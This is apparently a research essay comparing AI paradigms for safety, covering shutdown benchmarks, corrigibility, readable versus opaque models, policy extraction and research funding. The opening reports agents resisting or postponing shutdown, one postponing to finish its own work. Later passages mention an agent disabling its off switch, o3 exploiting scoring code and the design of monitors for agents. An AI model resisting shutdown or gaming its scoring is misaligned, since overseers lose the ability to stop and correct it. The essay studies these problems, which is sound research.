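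Caution doesn't explain every case, because 60.8% of the failures in the developers' sessions came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 postponed one confirmed shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Agents in those sessions failed to stop after 2.7% of direct requests and 0.3% of messages cancelling the task. On SWE-bench, the most common trigger was a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget, which Kimi K3 once took as a reason to work faster.

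A failure to stop can mean different things. *SurvAIval* (2026) distinguishes open objection, delay, covert deception and direct interference with the shutdown. It treats whether the shutdown still happens as a separate question, since an agent can object and then comply. In most of the benchmark failures, the agent simply carried on with the task. In 18.5% of the failures in the developers' sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. Biyani and colleagues also warn that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score.

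*The Law of Stop* emphasises that a model's output has no effect until some program executes it. A developer can therefore build the stop into that program, so that stopping does not depend on the model obeying the order. This is Carey's hard-coded shutdown, and it has the same weakness if the agent can access the program or copy itself elsewhere.

### Systems with no reason to resist

The loan tree never resists interruption or correction, but it is corrigible only in a limited sense. Soares and colleagues also wanted a corrigible system to avoid deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops. The tree does not deceive anyone, but if the bank's override stops working, it keeps issuing decisions without alerting anyone. Their definition also refers to cooperation despite an incentive to resist, and the tree has no such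 incentive.

For the bank, a system with no reason to resist may be better than one trained to cooperate, because the bank doesn't have to rely on that training having worked. This is also part of the appeal of Scientist AI, if it really has no goals. But the loan tree's advantage comes from its job rather than from being a decision tree. It makes each decision separately, and no later reward depends on the tree staying in use. A decision tree could also control the agent in the off-switch grid. It would first test whether the freezing tile is active and, if so, send the agent to the button. This tree would disable its off switch as reliably as A2C did, although anyone could read the branch that does it.

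Some researchers are trying to build agents that pursue goals but have no reason to resist being shut down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed that an agent should have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It would then try to do well in the time it has without trying to get more. Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained deep RL agents this way in small grid worlds. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently and to choose almost at random between a short run and a longer one. Thorstad objects that there are often good reasons to prefer a longer run. Such an agent would still choose the short run about half the time, no matter how many more coins it could collect in the longer one.

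## What a more transparent or provable model costs in capability

Cullen's coin-collecting agents lose some performance by tolerating shutdown, and a bank that insists on a readable or provable model may also lose some, usually in accuracy. The loss depends mostly on the task and is often smallest for tables of data.

### Loan data with many good models

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares several types of model on loan data from the 2018 FICO competition. The models predict default from 23 facts about a borrower's credit history. About half the borrowers in the data defaulted, so guessing would be right about half the time. Boosted trees were right 72.3% of the time, an eight-layer neural network 72.2%, and a single tree with seven leaves about 72%. The most accurate model, at 73.8%, was a two-layer additive model that people can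 read. Accuracy varied by about two points from one test sample to another, so these differences are weak evidence that any one model is better than the others.

Rudin explains this by the noise in loan outcomes, since two borrowers with identical records may behave differently. Suppose a complex model and a simple one disagree about 10% of applicants, and the complex model always picks the likelier outcome. If that outcome has a 55% probability, the complex model is correct for 55% of these applicants and the simple one for 45%. Across all applicants, the complex model is one percentage point more accurate, compared with ten points if there were no noise. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that noise makes complex models overfit, which leads analysts who test on new data to choose simpler ones.

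In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) limits the argument to noisy problems. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a network can keep gaining accuracy by finding subtler patterns, and complex networks dominate work on images and language. She also disputes the verdict of Leo Breiman, the statistician behind random forests, who gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Breiman was grading his own method, CART, which chooses one split at a time. Newer algorithms search for the best small tree as a whole, and one found the seven-leaf loan tree in 8.1 seconds.

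### What the leaderboards add

Rudin goes further and says that complex networks cannot make a dent in many noisy problems. Current rankings make this harder to accept. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a public leaderboard that compares methods on 51 real data sets and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means that a method should win on about 91% of data sets. *TabAbax* (2026) reprints the ratings from October 2026:

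| Method | Type | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 1,957 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | Boosted trees | 1,411 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine, tuned | Readable additive model | 1,220 |
| Linear model, tuned | Weighted sum | 949 |

The Explainable Boosting Machine makes predictions by adding up the values of learned curves, which people can plot. Its rating implies it would beat LightGBM on about a quarter of data sets and Kumo-Tabular on about one in 70.

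However, a method that wins often may win by only tiny margins. *TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared the two types on eight medical data sets. Their results were mostly close, and boosted trees won on both sets of intensive-care records. The ranking also depends on which data sets a benchmark includes. TabArena covers only tasks where a random split into training and test cases makes sense. *Beyond IID* (2026) added tasks in which the test cases come from later dates or from new groups, such as unfamiliar hospitals. In June, boosted trees and ordinary networks still led on large data sets and on new groups, but newer foundation models had taken the overall lead by October.

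The TabArena list includes no models made of a single decision tree. The tree-based models that do well there are ensembles, and Erickson and colleagues found that even these generally do best when several tuned versions are combined. Combining a hundred trees, each with three levels of tests, into a single tree could produce one with 300 levels. Since ensembles are about as hard to explain as neural networks, a bank that chooses trees for their place on a leaderboard usually loses the readability trees are known for.

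A bank can't choose between a readable model and an opaque one from the FICO result or the leaderboard alone. It would have to train the best of each on its own records. If the readable model were 72% accurate and the opaque one 74%, the readable model would make 200 more mistakes per 10,000 applicants, and the bank could weigh these against the faults its staff expect to find by reading the model.

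### Copying a network's policy into a tree

Readable models, such as decision trees, are harder to train for agents that act over time. Neural networks learn through small adjustments to their weights, but a small change to a tree's threshold usually changes no decision, so there is no useful gradient to guide training. *SPOT* (2025) calls the search for a good tree policy "notoriously difficult" for this reason.

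Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained a network first and then copied its behaviour into a decision tree. Their method, VIPER, lets the current tree play, records what the network would have done in each situation, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. Letting the tree play matters because its mistakes lead to situations that the network would seldom reach.

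VIPER also trains the tree more on situations where a mistake matters more. It weights each situation by the value of the network's choice minus the value of the worst action. If the ball in a game of Pong is far away and the two values are 10 and 9.9, the weight is 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the values are 10 and 0, the weight is 10, making this situation 100 times as likely to enter the training sample. On Atari Pong, the tree needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score without this weighting and 769 with it.

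| Task | Tree size | Score: tree / network | What the researchers proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21 / 21 | How far the inputs can change, in five situations, before the tree changes its move |
| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes | 250 / 250 | The tree never loses, after a repair |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 nodes | 200 / 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps |
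| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 / 4,189 | Nothing |

In simplified Pong, the tree had played perfectly in testing, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The researchers could see which decision was at fault, added a test at the top of the tree to override it, and proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. Nobody knows whether the original network had other faults, but it did not fail from that position, so copying it into a tree had introduced this one.

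The robustness checks on VIPER's decision tree for Atari Pong took under three seconds each. Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on each of four comparable checks of a network and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Network verifiers have improved greatly since then. VIPER's trees are also too deep for people to work through themselves, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

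### Where the copies fall behind

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues tested how far this approach extends. They copied trained networks into about 40,000 small policies, including linear formulas, trees and much smaller networks, and wrote policies out as plain Python programs to compare them. Some fairly simple programs solved Pong, whose state was described by 20 numbers, and half-cheetah, which has 17. None solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180. The small networks also failed at Seaquest, so the difficulty was not specific to trees. The type of model with the best balance of simplicity and performance varied by task. It was a small network for a lunar-landing task and a tree for Pong.

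In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), decision trees with a maximum size of 1,024 nearly matched the corresponding neural networks on most simple control tasks. On lunar landing, one tree outscored its network, 233 to 149. But trees scored much lower than networks on half-cheetah (5,023 to 8,898) and on Walker2d, a walking robot (1,815 to 3,917).

Whether those trees are good enough depends on the standard. Kohler and colleagues count half-cheetah as solved at 3,000 points and Walker2d at 2,000. By that standard, the half-cheetah tree succeeds despite scoring 44% less than its network, and the Walker2d tree narrowly fails. A developer could therefore use the half-cheetah tree if the robot only has to run, but not if it has to run as fast as possible.

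A tree also needs useful inputs, because each of its tests normally uses only one feature. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives this as the reason trees cannot beat networks on very large data sets with poorly defined features. A single pixel, for example, contains almost no information about what is in a picture. Both Pong studies avoided this problem by giving the tree the positions of objects instead of the image.

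### Can the valuable abilities be written as rules?

Nobody has turned a leading language model into readable rules. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that nobody can, by the following proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose people could fully explain a language model.
2. They would then have a set of readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
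3. Such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules.
4. Expert systems are much weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the second step.

Cheng concludes that the abilities that make language models better than expert systems are exactly those that rules cannot capture. If so, transparency would greatly reduce capability, because people could read only the abilities that computers already had 40 years ago.

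Cheng's explanation is that skilled behaviour depends on many continuous quantities that all affect one another. One example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, whose best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the cut and the wear on the blade, which also affect one another. Cheng extends the claim to robots that learn such skills by trial and error.

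The third step is the weakest. The failure of expert systems shows that interviewing specialists did not produce good enough rules, but there are other ways to get rules, such as VIPER's method of extracting them from a trained network. In the cart task, the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation of the pole all affect one another, yet a tree with a single test keeps the pole up. The half-cheetah tree scored 96% as high as its network. These results count against the claim about learned skills in general, though the tasks are far simpler than conversation.

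Cheng also concedes that a "sufficiently thick manual" could in theory cover every case. In a sense, such a manual already exists, since a computer runs a language model by following a finite list of exact instructions, but the manual is far too long to read. That leaves the weaker claim, close to a theorem Cheng cites, that any explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong on some inputs. A short explanation could still be right on nearly all inputs, or on all those that matter for one job.

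Even if a model could never be explained completely, the unexplained part would not necessarily be the part that makes it useful. For example, researchers traced how a weight-sparse transformer closes quotation marks, an ability that is useful for writing code.

AI-written programs are a further difficulty for Cheng. Claude Code wrote Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 network verification competition. The program consists entirely of explicit rules, but it does a job that no expert system of the 1980s could do. Cheng may still be right in practice about the language model, where the ability to write the program remains. A bank can ask a language model to write a loan program instead of deciding on loans, so that auditors have to understand only the program.

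People can check a result without understanding what produced it, as Bastani and colleagues did when they proved facts about a decision tree copied from an opaque network. Cheng objects that if a larger AI explains a smaller one, someone would still have to explain the larger one, but this isn't necessary if people can check the explanation. Cheng also advises limiting what a language model can access instead of trusting its training, which is sensible whether or not the proof works.

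### Which part of a hybrid a guarantee covers

Many systems combine a neural network with a decision tree, a formula or a program. The aim is to get the network's abilities and the other part's guarantees, but a proof about one part still leaves assumptions about the rest unproven.

| Hybrid | What a proof can cover | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A network locates objects in an image and a tree chooses the action | The tree's choice for any given positions | Whether the positions are right |
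| A network reads a data set and produces an additive model | Every decision by that additive model | Whether the next model it produces will be as good |
| A language model writes a program | Whether the program meets its specification | Whether the specification is right, and what else the language model does |

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* reports that recent work on readable game-playing agents assumes a deep-learning system that finds the objects in the game. Without such a system, tree methods have needed hand-designed features or inputs that already have a clear structure, according to *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025).

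A robustness proof can show how accurate a network supplying the tree's inputs has to be. In the five Atari Pong situations that Bastani and colleagues checked, the tree's move stayed the same for input changes up to a limit that ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. If a network supplied those inputs with errors of at most 0.4, its errors would not affect any of the five moves. Proving that the errors stay that small is a separate problem. If the network kept its errors within 0.4 in 99.9% of frames, and the errors were independent, it would still exceed 0.4 at least once in about 63% of 1,000-frame games.

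When a network supplies a decision tree's inputs, people sometimes don't know what those inputs mean. The lunar-landing trees in *ReShap* (2026) test position, speed, angle and leg contact, but its Atari trees test 16 features, labelled F₁ to F₁₆, that a network extracts from the image. Someone could prove that an Atari tree always moves left when F₃ is above some threshold, but an auditor would have to find out what F₃ measures to understand the result.

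*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, an example of the second design. GAMformer takes a data set and produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. If a bank uses only those curves to score applicants, the network plays no part in the decisions. The bank can check that the curve for account balance never falls, which proves that a higher balance never lowers an applicant's score. It has to repeat the check whenever the network produces new curves.

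A system that uses only a tree also relies on assumptions if it acts in the world. The proof that the pole stays up used a simplified version of the cart's physics, so it applies to the tree only under that approximation.

### Which capability level to compare at

Comparing the safety of techniques at equal capability assumes that developers have already settled how capable the system should be. In the comments on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a critic defended RL with such a comparison, and Brandes replied that it was "wrong to condition on" a capability level at all. Brandes thought developers should first make sure to stay below a dangerous level, and only then ask which technique is safest.

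The critic thought that economic and political incentives would keep capabilities research going anyway, and that dangerous abilities were acceptable if the safeguards were strong enough. The critic's example was GPT-4, which had knowledge useful for building weapons but usually refused to reveal it. Brandes wanted to put the limit first even with robust safeguards.

They disagreed more about what to hold constant in the comparison than about RL itself. The critic accepted that adding RL to a given language model makes it riskier, and rated Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as riskier than Gemini 2.0 Flash. But given two unknown systems with the same test scores, the critic would worry more about the one that did all its reasoning internally.

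A hypothetical example shows how both could be right. Suppose technique A can reach a capability of at most 50, where the risk of a serious accident is 2%. Technique B has a risk of only 1% at 50, but developers can push it to 100, where the risk is 10%. B is safer at equal capability, but if developers always push a technique to its limit, choosing B leads to a 10% risk and choosing A to 2%. A's advantage disappears if a competitor builds B anyway.

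Brandes's argument therefore depends on a limit that also binds competitors, and Brandes admitted that stopping open-ended RL would be "a very tall order". The critic's argument depends on RL replacing the development of stronger underlying models. In late 2024, the critic believed that OpenAI's reasoning models were already discouraging work on GPT-5, but OpenAI released GPT-5 the following year. The critic was right that capabilities research would continue, but companies have kept building stronger language models and used RL to improve them.

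## Using paradigm comparisons to choose research

A funder of safety research has to choose between making language models safer and backing a different kind of AI that companies may never adopt. Comparing paradigms could help with this choice. It could steer developers towards paradigms that are safer to begin with. It could reveal safety problems that nobody has studied in a particular paradigm, such as how to interrupt a system built by an evolutionary algorithm. It could also help researchers judge which of their results will still be useful after the field changes its methods.

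### Looking for gaps by counting papers

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues looked for neglected combinations of AI technique and safety issue in AI Topics, an archive run by the AI society AAAI. They used about 111,000 documents from 1970 to 2017, of which about 11,000 were research papers and the rest mostly news and other media. A program searched titles, abstracts and tags for terms from 14 categories of technique and 10 of artefact. The word "perceptron", for example, counted towards neural networks. A search for more than 100 safety terms found about 21,000 documents, but only about 1,500 of these were research papers. The team sorted the safety terms into 22 groups of issues, such as interpretability and adversarial attacks, and counted the recent papers that mentioned each pair of technique and issue.

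Some of the gaps they found look real. Papers on adversarial attacks mentioned only neural networks, although Papernot and colleagues had shown in 2016 that a decision tree could be easier to fool than a deep network. Few papers linked Bayesian or evolutionary methods to any safety issue.

Other gaps may not be real. The count showed no link between reinforcement learning (RL) and the problems of safe exploration and side effects, yet *AI Safety Gridworlds* had tested RL agents on both in 2017. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that the archive may not cover the places where researchers publish such work. They also found little on privacy in RL, but that gap is reasonable because RL uses less personal data than other techniques do.

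Small numbers of papers make the gaps harder to interpret. There are 308 pairs of technique and issue (14 × 22), so 1,500 papers would give about five per pair if each paper mentioned one of each. Suppose 3% of the papers mention Bayesian methods and 2% mention interruption. If the two topics were unrelated, we would expect about 0.9 papers to mention both, so finding none would not suggest neglect. Including artefacts raises the number of combinations to 3,080, about twice the number of papers.

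A paper that mentions both a paradigm and a safety issue doesn't necessarily study them together. For example, an abstract that recommends decision trees because neural networks are hard to interpret would count as work on the interpretability of both. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues want researchers to state which techniques, artefacts and issues they cover and which they leave out, which would make later counts more reliable. They also warn against setting priorities by how often a paradigm appears in research. Personal assistants, for instance, were already widely used and raised many safety problems, but they didn't correspond to any especially prominent research paradigm.

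### How late safety research arrives

The counts also suggested that safety researchers are slow to react to shifts in AI research. Knowledge representation and reasoning, the category that includes logic, had its largest share of AI research in the mid-1980s and its largest share of safety research in the early 1990s. The share for agents peaked in AI research in the late 1990s and in safety research in the early 2000s. From several such gaps, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues estimated a lag of about five years.

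This estimate comes from very few cases. One of the other cases was "extractors", a type of artefact that includes expert systems. Expert systems were a major use of knowledge representation, so this is probably the same wave counted twice. The archive also averages only about 31 safety papers a year, and presumably has far fewer from the 1980s, so a handful of papers could move a peak by several years.

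The lag now seems shorter. Brandes criticised the training of OpenAI's reasoning models within months of the first one's release in 2024, and Korbak and colleagues argued for monitoring chains of thought the following year. The comparison is loose because these were early papers rather than the peak of a trend.

Safety research also includes few studies of people or deployed systems. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 72% were about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Almost 94% relied on automated measurements, about 1% studied people, and 0.8%, or roughly 17 papers, used evidence from deployed systems. The gap matters for comparing paradigms because automated measurements would have missed the main result of the house-price experiments, in which people who saw a model's weights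 became worse at noticing its mistakes.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped which terms appear together in peer-reviewed safety papers. One of the four clusters of terms it found contains neural networks, random forests and support vector machines (an older kind of classifier), along with robustness to noise and performance on new data. Robustness researchers evidently work on similar problems whichever of these models they use, so a funder who divided the budget by model type might pay for the same work several times.

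### MIRI's search for new foundations

The most direct way to steer AI towards a safer paradigm is to invent one, which MIRI began trying to do in 2017. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes a search for new "low-level foundations for optimization" to replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments to their weights. MIRI wanted to replace what Domingos calls optimisation, whereas the usual ranking of decision trees above neural networks is mostly about what he calls representation.

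Soares's reason was an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but it produced people who use birth control. Gradient descent might likewise produce a very capable system whose goals differ from those its developers trained it to pursue. Soares thought an advanced AI built on the same principles as the systems of 2018 would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made it much more robust.

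The new method had to be about as widely applicable as gradient descent, but easier to understand and direct. It did not have to be as fast or as easy to use, and Soares acknowledged that it would not soon handle tasks like sorting cat pictures. MIRI also didn't want to return to the symbolic AI of earlier decades. Its researchers built software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic. They kept their results private by default. Soares wrote that none of them expected to abandon the research soon.

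Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. The work had also been going too slowly to finish by the time MIRI thought others might build powerful AI. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI stayed just as pessimistic about most other approaches to alignment.

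MIRI's failure is weak evidence about whether a safer paradigm is possible, because it was one attempt by a small organisation over about four years. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could tell which of Soares's explanations was correct. If the theory was wrong, a team with a better one might succeed, but if the problem is too hard, another team would probably fail too. MIRI published too little for outsiders to judge which is true. A funder of similar work could ask for a public account of any failure, with dangerous details removed.

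### The case for working on existing methods

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had argued for the opposite strategy in 2016. He thought there was a reasonable chance, above 10%, that developers would build AI as capable as people without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He called such AI "prosaic AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

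Christiano's main reason was that researchers already had learning algorithms to work with, so they could start at once. He argued that not knowing the details of future systems limited their progress less than people assumed. If the most likely design has probability p, knowing the design in advance can speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p. With four equally likely designs, for example, researchers who pick one have a 25% chance of being right, so advance knowledge would make their work at most four times as productive. He also expected any powerful AI to share many techniques with existing systems.

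Some people at MIRI thought that nobody could align prosaic AGI. Christiano replied that this is a claim about every possible solution and that nobody had an argument rigorous enough to support it. He added that if it were true, good evidence for it would be very valuable, because developers would know that they couldn't catch up on safety after building such a system and that they would have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe.

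Google DeepMind has since made a similar bet part of its safety plan. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that the current paradigm will remain the main way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. They argue that more computation, more data and better algorithms have driven progress, and that all three trends could continue at about their historical rates until 2030, which would keep making systems more capable. They also see no mature alternative with similar promise. Any rival paradigm would start with less money and expertise, and investors have less reason to look for one while the current paradigm keeps improving.

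DeepMind's researchers also consider what would happen if they were wrong. If progress stalled, much of their research would be less relevant, but so would the dangers it addresses. If a new paradigm took over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. An outside funder could treat this second possibility as a reason to spend a little on alternatives, since DeepMind's plan offers the least protection if that happens.

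Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly, as using large amounts of computation and data, through learning and search, with increasingly efficient algorithms. A language model that reasoned in hidden states instead of words would still fit this definition. But that change would remove the limit on how much unreadable reasoning a model can do, and that limit is what makes chains of thought worth monitoring. A safety method can therefore stop working even if the paradigm, as they define it, continues.

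### The paradigmatic gap

In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Gauthier questioned whether safety work on existing systems would still be relevant when much more powerful ones arrived. His example was New York in the 1890s, which had over 100,000 horses. Their waste was a serious threat to public health, and a sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove it. Cars then made that problem irrelevant and brought new ones, such as exhaust fumes. Some old problems remained, such as collisions with pedestrians, but the safety measures changed, for example from calming runaway horses to fitting cars with airbags.

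Gauthier called this the "paradigmatic gap". He listed assumptions that machine learning researchers might abandon, including gradient-based learning, reinforcement learning and the separation between training a system and using it. He thought most would probably be obsolete within decades.

Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike went through Gauthier's list at a conference later that year. He had used the grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a paper they co-wrote, as an example of work that might not last. For each assumption, they scored out of ten how much safety research relied on it and how likely it was to hold for general AI. They described the scores as quick, intuitive judgements. The table summarises their views and adds a rough comparison with language models in 2026. An audience member suggested the last assumption.

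| Assumption | Krakovna and Leike in 2018 | Language models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents learn from rewards | Safety work relies on it heavily, and it will very probably hold | Developers routinely use RL |
| Agents choose from a discrete set of actions | Safety work relies on it heavily, but it may not hold | Models choose tokens from a fixed list, though they can combine these into new programs |
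| Training ends before use begins | Useful for early versions of safety methods and easy to relax | Mostly true, though prompts can change behaviour without changing the weights |
| Systems learn by gradient descent | Much work on objectives doesn't depend on it | Still true |
| The agent is separate from its environment | Safety work relies on it heavily, and it is moderately likely to hold | Less true of agents that can edit files on the computers that run them |

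Most of the assumptions have held so far, which favours Christiano's strategy. But Gauthier was predicting changes over decades, and only eight years have passed. Krakovna and Leike also defended such work with Gauthier's own analogy. Someone who imagined extremely fast horses in 1890 could have invented seat belts, brakes and roads without pedestrians, all of which would have been useful for cars. The same person might also have worried that high speed would harm the human body, which it turned out not to do. Krakovna thought that preparing early was worth a few unfounded worries of this kind.

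### Which results have lasted

The history of AI safety suggests that problems tend to outlast solutions when methods change. Eurisko (around 1980), evolved programs, game-playing agents and OpenAI's o3 all exploited flawed measures of success. A designer could have stopped the CoastRunners boat from going in circles by changing how the game awarded points, but that fix would not have kept o3 away from the scoring code.

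Results about a particular learning rule can remain true but lose their importance. For example, Orseau and Armstrong's proof about Q-learning covers few of the agents people worry about today, because developers mostly train language models with other RL methods.

Researchers can sometimes adapt an old solution to a new architecture, as Liu and colleagues did when they reused ReLU verification methods on transformers. Anyone who dismissed ReLU verification in 2017 because the architecture might change would have overlooked this possibility.

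Very general results are the least likely to become obsolete, but they can be hard to apply. The off-switch theorem doesn't depend on whether the robot uses a neural network or a logic program, so it also applies to language models. But developers have no established way to check whether a language model has the kind of uncertainty about what people want that the theorem requires.

Researchers can make the judgement more explicit by listing what a result assumes and estimating how likely each assumption is to last. If a method depends on three independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is about 51%. In practice, assumptions are seldom independent. A new paradigm that dropped gradient descent would probably break other assumptions too, so failures would tend to occur together, and the chance that all three hold would be higher than 51%.

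### What adoption does to the ranking

A safer paradigm reduces risk only if developers use it. Suppose that project A is an attempt to build a new kind of AI that would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 50%, but has only a 2% chance of adoption. Project B is a better monitor for existing language models. It would cut the risk by only 2%, but has a 95% chance of adoption. The expected reductions are

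A: 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.010
B: 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019

If the projects cost the same, B is almost twice as good, although A would be 25 times as effective if developers adopted it. A becomes the better choice when its chance of adoption exceeds 0.019 / 0.50, or 3.8%. All these numbers are invented, and few people could reliably tell a 2% chance from a 4% one. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

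| Assumption | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| A has a 5% chance of adoption | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| The developers who would adopt A cause only 40% of the risk | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| There is a 10% chance that a change of paradigm makes B useless | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Companies would have done half of B without the grant | 0.010 | 0.0095 |

The 2% is the chance that the research succeeds, which might be 10%, multiplied by the chance that developers then adopt the result, which might be 20%. MIRI's project failed at the research step. Adoption may be the harder step for Scientist AI, because Dung and Mai doubt that companies would accept less capable systems. ARIA's programme partly avoids the adoption problem by funding proof tools that developers can use with the AI they already have.

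The last row of the table matters because companies already fund some kinds of safety research. Of the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues classified, 31 (39%) were about improving human feedback and 19 (24%) were about interpreting models' internal workings. Only two (about 3%) were about safety by design, a category that covers formal guarantees and other possible alternatives to deep learning, including theoretical work on agency and attempts to copy the human brain in software.

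Companies have commercial reasons for this pattern. Training with human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass its maker. Safety by design is unlikely to improve products soon, attracts little public attention and is too speculative for regulators to require. An outside grant for it is therefore less likely to replace money a company would have spent anyway.

But 3% may be enough. Researchers may avoid a field because it is unpromising, and Delaney and colleagues say that their figures alone are not enough to identify good funding opportunities. Their count also leaves out unpublished research and stops in July 2024.

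Funders can support more than one kind of project. If a second grant to B would achieve half as much as the first, it would be worth 0.0095, slightly less than a first grant to A, so a funder with two grants should give one to each. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, spread its 2025 call for proposals, *TAIS RFP*, across 21 research areas. The summary in *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* lists "more transparent architectures" and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence" among them. The funder expected to spend roughly $40m in five months, according to Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*.

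Funders have also paid for research on paradigms themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* (2023) describes a recommended grant of $220,000 to Hernández-Orallo. One of the project's research questions is how to trade off general systems with limited capability against less general but more capable systems.

### A comparison that could change a funder's mind

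The adoption calculation suggests that a useful comparison would have to measure how much capability and money developers would give up by using each paradigm. If A's chance of adoption stays at 2%, A beats B only if it removes more than 95% of the risk (0.019 / 0.02), so another demonstration that A is easy to read would be unlikely to change the funder's decision. Evidence that developers would give up little by using A might change it, because it could raise A's chance of adoption above 3.8%.

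The comparison should use a task that matters for advanced AI and that several paradigms could plausibly do. One candidate is monitoring an AI agent by reading each action it proposes and blocking the dangerous ones. The monitor could be a short list of rules, boosted trees, an ordinary language model or a weight-sparse transformer. Each version should have the same budget and a team that wants it to win, because outperforming a badly built alternative is weak evidence that a paradigm is better.

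All the monitors would first have to meet the same standard, such as catching at least 95% of harmful actions while blocking at most 1% of harmless ones. If no rule list qualified, the researchers would lower the required catch rate in steps until one did. The total reduction would measure how much detection they give up for readability. They would also record how much each monitor cost to build and run.

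They would then train each type of monitor at least 20 times, with different random seeds and samples of data, and test the ones that qualified:

- For transparency, experts would look for a planted fault, such as a monitor that approves any command containing a certain file name. The measure is the share of faults they find in a day.
- For verifiability, software would try to prove a fixed list of requirements, such as that the monitor never lets an agent delete the audit log.
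- For ease of correction, developers would fix one wrong decision and count how many unrelated decisions changed.
- For distribution shift, attackers would invent new methods after training ended, and the researchers would measure how far the catch rate fell.

If experts found 60% of the faults in one type of monitor and 40% in another, about 100 independent audits of each type would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The audits should cover many separately trained monitors, because 100 audits of one rule list would reveal little about rule lists in general. If monitors of the same type varied greatly, the researchers would need more audits. In that case, the funder might do better to pay for ways to test individual monitors than for a new paradigm.

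The researchers should also repeat the comparison with simpler and more complex agents. For example, the rule list might match the language model when agents only edit spreadsheets, but fall 20 points behind when they manage a company's servers. Its greater transparency would then be of little use for the most capable agents.

Before anyone sees the results, the funder should write down which results would change its funding decision, and ask developers what would persuade them to switch. With the invented numbers, the funder might agree to back A if a readable monitor met the full standard at no more than twice the running cost, because developers' answers implied a 5% chance of adoption in that case. A would then be worth 0.025 and B 0.019. If the best readable monitor caught only 80% of harmful actions and developers said they wouldn't use it, the funder would back B.
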